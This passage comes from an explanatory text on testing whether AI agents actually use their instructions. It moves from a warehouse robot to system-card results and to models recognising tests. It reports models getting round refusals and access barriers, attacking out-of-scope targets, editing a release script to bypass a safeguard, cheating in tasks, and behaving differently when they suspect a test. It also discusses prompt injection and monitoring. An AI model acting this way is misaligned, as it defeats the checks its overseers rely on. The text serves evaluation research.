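The testers write down each intended input and the action it should change in terms specific enough to test, such as "the robot takes another aisle when the lamp is lit" rather than "the robot uses the lamp." They train a simple classifier to predict each input from everything else the robot receives, and score it on work shifts left out of its training. They use only images from before the robot sets off, because later images show where the robot is going.

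| Intended input | What it should change | What predicted it in the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Written order naming a bay | Destination | The crate's colour, 97% of the time |
| Lamp at the entrance to a closed aisle | Route | A barrier across the aisle, in 198 of 200 closures |
| Weight sensor | Speed | Nothing the classifier could find |

The four bays are equally common, so uncertainty about the order starts at 2 bits. If the exceptions are spread evenly over the other bays, seeing the crate's colour reduces this to 0.24 bits. By the information bound, reading the order can add at most that much information. A robot that sorted by colour and never used an order would still deliver 97 per cent of crates correctly.

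Overall accuracy can be misleading for the lamp. It was lit in only 200 recordings, so a classifier that always answered "off" would be right 99 per cent of the time. The testers need to measure their classifier's accuracy on the 200 closures. The weight sensor is a lower priority, though the robot's larger network might have found a cue that the classifier missed, such as how far the arm sags under a heavy crate.

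### Building cases and swapping the order

These scores show where neglect would have little effect on the robot's performance in training. To find out whether the robot has learned to neglect an input, the testers can start by sorting the results they already have. In 1,000 ordinary test deliveries, about 30 orders will not match the crate's colour, and failures concentrated in those 30 would be an early warning of neglect.

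They then deliberately pair each colour with the three bays it doesn't usually go to, which gives 12 mismatched combinations, and set these up in many different layouts. A person drives the robot through each one to confirm that the delivery is possible. Testing the lamp requires a closure in which it is lit but there is no barrier. The reverse case, a barrier with the lamp off, reveals little about whether the robot uses the lamp, because the robot should stop for a barrier anyway.

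Some inputs disappear before the robot has finished acting on them, as when the order vanishes once the robot lifts the crate, and the designers expect the robot to remember them. Déletang and colleagues point out that it is often easier for an agent to store information in its surroundings, for example in its own position, than in its memory, and that nobody can detect this without intervening. The warehouse robot might turn towards the right bay while the order is visible and then drive straight ahead. Turning it round halfway would reveal that it was relying on its direction. Déletang and colleagues use a simulator that can return to any moment in a run and continue from there with one thing changed, which makes such tests easy to run.

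Suppose the testers use 160 scenes, 40 for each colour. They run each scene twice from the same starting state, once with the usual order for that colour and once with an order for a different bay.

| Crate | Usual order: reached the named bay | Different order: reached the named bay | Different order: went to the colour's usual bay | Different order: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (40 scenes) | 39 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
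| Other colours (120 scenes) | 117 | 108 | 6 | 6 |

The robot followed the different order in 69 per cent of scenes overall, but it nearly always did so for most crates and almost never for blue ones. Blue crates with an unusual order make up only 0.75 per cent of normal work, so an ordinary test of 1,000 deliveries would include seven or eight, and the failures would look like scattered mistakes.

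The robot might be bad at driving to the other bays with whatever is in the blue crates. To check, the testers cover the blue crates in grey cloth and repeat the different orders. The robot now reaches the named bay in 34 of 40 scenes, so it could do the task, and the colour was diverting it.

### Looking inside, then retraining

The swaps show that the robot neglects the order when the crate is blue, but not whether the network still encodes it. Suppose a probe, trained and scored on an equal mix of colours and bays, identifies the order 98 per cent of the time. The testers then take the network's activity from a run with a grey crate and the same order, copy it into the blue-crate run, and find that the robot usually goes to the named bay. The order was therefore available and could control the robot, which suggests that the network needs practice in using the order more than it needs a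 better way of reading it.

The designers record more deliveries in which blue crates go to every bay. They can't easily tell in advance how many they need, because placing the coin away from the end in 2 per cent of levels was enough in CoinRun but not in some later maze games. They could also change the training method, as LangForce does, but either way they have to test the new robot from the beginning.

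The retest should use scenes that played no part in finding or repairing the fault. It should also include some combinations of colour and bay missing from the new recordings, to test whether the robot follows orders in general. The classifier needs to be rerun too, because if the operators made all the new recordings on one afternoon, the afternoon light may now distinguish the crates for which the order matters. Using an agent's training history to predict the next proxy it will rely on has so far worked only in small mazes.

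Retraining a language model can improve how it handles some conflicts between instructions but not others. OpenAI retrained an older model, GPT-5 Mini, to obey the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 on conflicts between the developer and the user. On conflicts between the system prompt and the developer, it stayed at 0.86. A retest limited to instructions from users would have missed this lack of improvement. A measure of how well people liked the model's answers fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

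### How many scenes are enough

Suppose the retrained robot makes no mistakes in 60 trials. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, the chance is still 4.6 per cent, so 60 clean trials can't exclude a true rate of about one in 20. In general, the highest rate that n clean trials leave plausible, with 95 per cent confidence, is

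p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent scenes without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

If the 60 trials were ten repetitions in each of six scenes, and the scene determines whether the robot follows its order, the testers have only six independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 39 per cent. Many agents are almost this consistent. The coding agents described earlier, for example, usually followed a given rule either every time or never.

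When repetitions agree only partly, an approximate formula gives the equivalent number of independent trials:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials per scene, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same scene. With ten trials in each of six scenes and a correlation of 0.5, the 60 trials provide about as much information as 11 independent trials.

Testers can use the same arithmetic to plan how many scenes to run. If a failure affects 2 per cent of scenes, the chance of missing it in n randomly chosen scenes is 0.98ⁿ. This chance first falls below 5 per cent at n = 149, since 0.98¹⁴⁸ is 0.0503 and 0.98¹⁴⁹ is 0.0493.

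That calculation assumes the robot always fails in an affected scene. If it fails only half the time, testers who run each scene once would need 299 scenes. Running each scene three times would reduce that to 170 scenes but take 510 runs, so testers who can easily create scenes need fewer runs if they use more scenes and run each one once.

The scenes must also be a random sample of the situations the testers want to describe. Hand-built mismatches are good for finding a fault, but the agent's failure rate on them isn't its failure rate in the warehouse.

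### Automated search for distinguishing cases

Testers can build mismatches only for proxies they have thought of. Minimax-regret training, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied as a remedy for goal misgeneralization, searches for difficult cases without being told what the proxy is. *Regret* is the reward an agent misses in a given level:

regret(π, level) = best possible expected return in the level − expected return of policy π

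Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary keeps choosing levels where the current policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. If a mouse always runs to the corner, the adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere. It would also keep sending the warehouse robot blue crates with unusual orders until the robot learned to deliver them.

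If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training ends within ε of that minimum, the policy's regret is at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of those levels it meets after release. Ordinary training lacks this theoretical guarantee. When the agent can't see the whole level, the bound is looser because even the best policy may have to guess.

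In practice, the adversary is a search program. One version stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also randomly edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the game with cheese in the corner, ordinary training succeeded only when distinguishing levels made up at least about 10 per cent of the mix, while every version of the search succeeded with 1 per cent. When ACCEL was given the best possible return for each level, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

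Designers rarely know the best possible return. The practical alternative was to estimate regret from the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance in levels with few chests, so the estimated regret was misleading. The same problem could occur with the warehouse robot. If it had never taken a blue crate to the third bay, the search might treat that delivery as impossible and look elsewhere.

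The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels. If a programmer scored deliveries there by the old sorting rule, which puts blue crates in the first bay, the search would not flag a robot that ignored its orders.

Finally, the search must be able to reach a distinguishing level. If the original mix contains none, replaying levels from it can't help. ACCEL could still prevent the error when its edits could create some, for example by moving the cheese away from the corner. But if no accessible level separates the goal from its proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly has zero regret in every accessible level and satisfies the minimax objective as well as the intended policy does. The guarantee doesn't cover situations outside those levels, so designers would have to widen the simulator or use another approach. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention one, in which the agent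 asks an expert when a situation is unfamiliar.

### Checks compiled from written rules

For coding agents, designers can turn written instructions into programs that catch violations as they happen. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that does this for the rules in files such as AGENTS.md. If the agent tries to run a forbidden command, the system intercepts it and returns an error that names the rule. The system checks style rules by searching the code's structure, and checks rules about how parts of a project may depend on each other against a map of those dependencies. A language model judges compliance with rules that are too vague for a program to check, and issues warnings.

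Sharma tested the system on 300 repair tasks from 12 software projects, with GPT-5.2 as the coding model. A language model wrote the instruction files from each project's existing documentation. The compliance figure is the share of finished changes in which the compiled checks found no violation.

| Condition | Compliance | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instruction file and a reviewing language model | 50.3% | 52.3% |
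| Instruction file and compiled checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The checks that guided the agent in the last condition were also used to score all three conditions, which favours the last. When people reviewed 384 violations that the checks had found in the projects' existing code, they judged 82.8 per cent to be genuine, so some agents were probably following a mistaken version of a rule. The 50.3 per cent is also doubtful. The paper reports 151 clean changes out of 300 and 1.01 violations per change for both the compiled checks and the reviewing model's own verdicts, and two such different ways of judging are unlikely to agree so exactly.

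Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent uses its instructions. An agent might run a forbidden command, receive the error and switch to the permitted one. It would have done the same if the rule were missing from the file but the check remained, because it was responding to the error message. A better measure is how often the agent's first attempt complies, before any feedback, with and without the rule in its context. The 67.0 per cent comes closest to this, but Sharma didn't run the agent without the file, so the file's contribution is unknown.

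Enforcement can still prevent harm. A device that stops the warehouse robot at every lit lamp makes closed aisles safer, but it also hides that the robot ignores the lamps until someone installs the robot in a building without the device.

### What developers test before release

Developers report several tests of this kind in the documents they publish with new models. The most detailed of these documents is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), which compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 models.

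OpenAI built two tests after it had finished training Astra, so both were new to the model. In the first, a second model has just blocked a command and told the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs, while Astra never did. In the second, the agent meets a barrier in its environment, such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures doesn't prove a model will respect every restriction.

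The card also compares agents' behavior with and without a policy, a comparison that records of use lack. OpenAI gives this policy to its deployed agents to list the actions that need the user's approval. It ran workplace tasks under both conditions and counted unwanted outcomes, such as unauthorized purchases or leaked data.

| Model | Unwanted outcomes without the policy | Unwanted outcomes with the policy |
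|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy clearly influenced the three older models but made little difference to Astra, probably because training had already made it careful. Astra behaves better than the others, but these figures provide little evidence about whether it would follow a policy with different requirements. A substitution test could check this by replacing the policy with one that allows small purchases without approval, or one that requires approval for an action Astra normally takes freely.

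The card summarizes tests of Astra in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, varied one instruction. The model faced a difficult simulated hacking challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Most of the original 60 were therefore failures to infer a limit that nobody had stated clearly. In a subset of runs more likely to produce such attacks, Astra's written reasoning always considered what was in scope, but the model often attacked outside targets anyway.

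Other tests check that an input has no influence when it shouldn't. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of hidden instructions in its internal test, up from 96.23 per cent for its predecessor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. An agent that ignored web pages would pass these tests, so the results are informative only alongside tasks that require it to use what it reads.

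OpenAI looked for problems that no one had designed a test for by taking 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of coding agents and having Astra produce a new final turn for each. A monitoring model flagged 34 of Astra's turns for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one flagged turn, Astra edited a release script to make an exception to a safeguard that allowed software releases only from the main version of the code. At Astra's rate of 0.063 per cent, a tester would need about 4,800 independent tasks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one flagged turn.

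### When the model recognizes the test

All these results could mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. A robot trained only to imitate demonstrations probably can't tell a test from ordinary work, but language models often can. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation for leaving full results from one set of scenarios out of the release document for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was that the model had often stated that it was being tested.

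Models seem to be recognising tests more often. OpenAI found that its models, from o3 onwards, reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as reinforcement learning for capabilities went on. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1 per cent of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

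It is less clear how much recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found a large effect in a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. In a task where the model often cheated, adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of runs. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, cheating fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls this quick test in one environment very tentative, and the added line may have worked partly as a hint to behave well.

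Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 using readings of the model's internal activity. In 43 per cent of transcripts, a judging model found that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected something it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports this figure and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

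A model that suspects it is being tested might obey a restriction because it thinks someone is checking, or break one because it believes nothing real is at stake. Astra often considered that the hacking challenge might be simulated, and the UK institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced the attacks.

Replaying real tasks makes a model less likely to recognize that it is being tested, but doesn't prevent it. In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6 per cent of the time, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion of being tested, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But a model can recognize a test without saying so, and OpenAI also found that Astra controls what appears in its reasoning better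 than Sol does.

To check whether signs of a test change the agent's behavior, testers can run the same distinguishing case with and without a statement that it is a test, and compare how often the agent follows the instruction. A large difference means results from obvious tests won't carry over to ordinary use. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the agent may detect the test from other cues even without the statement.
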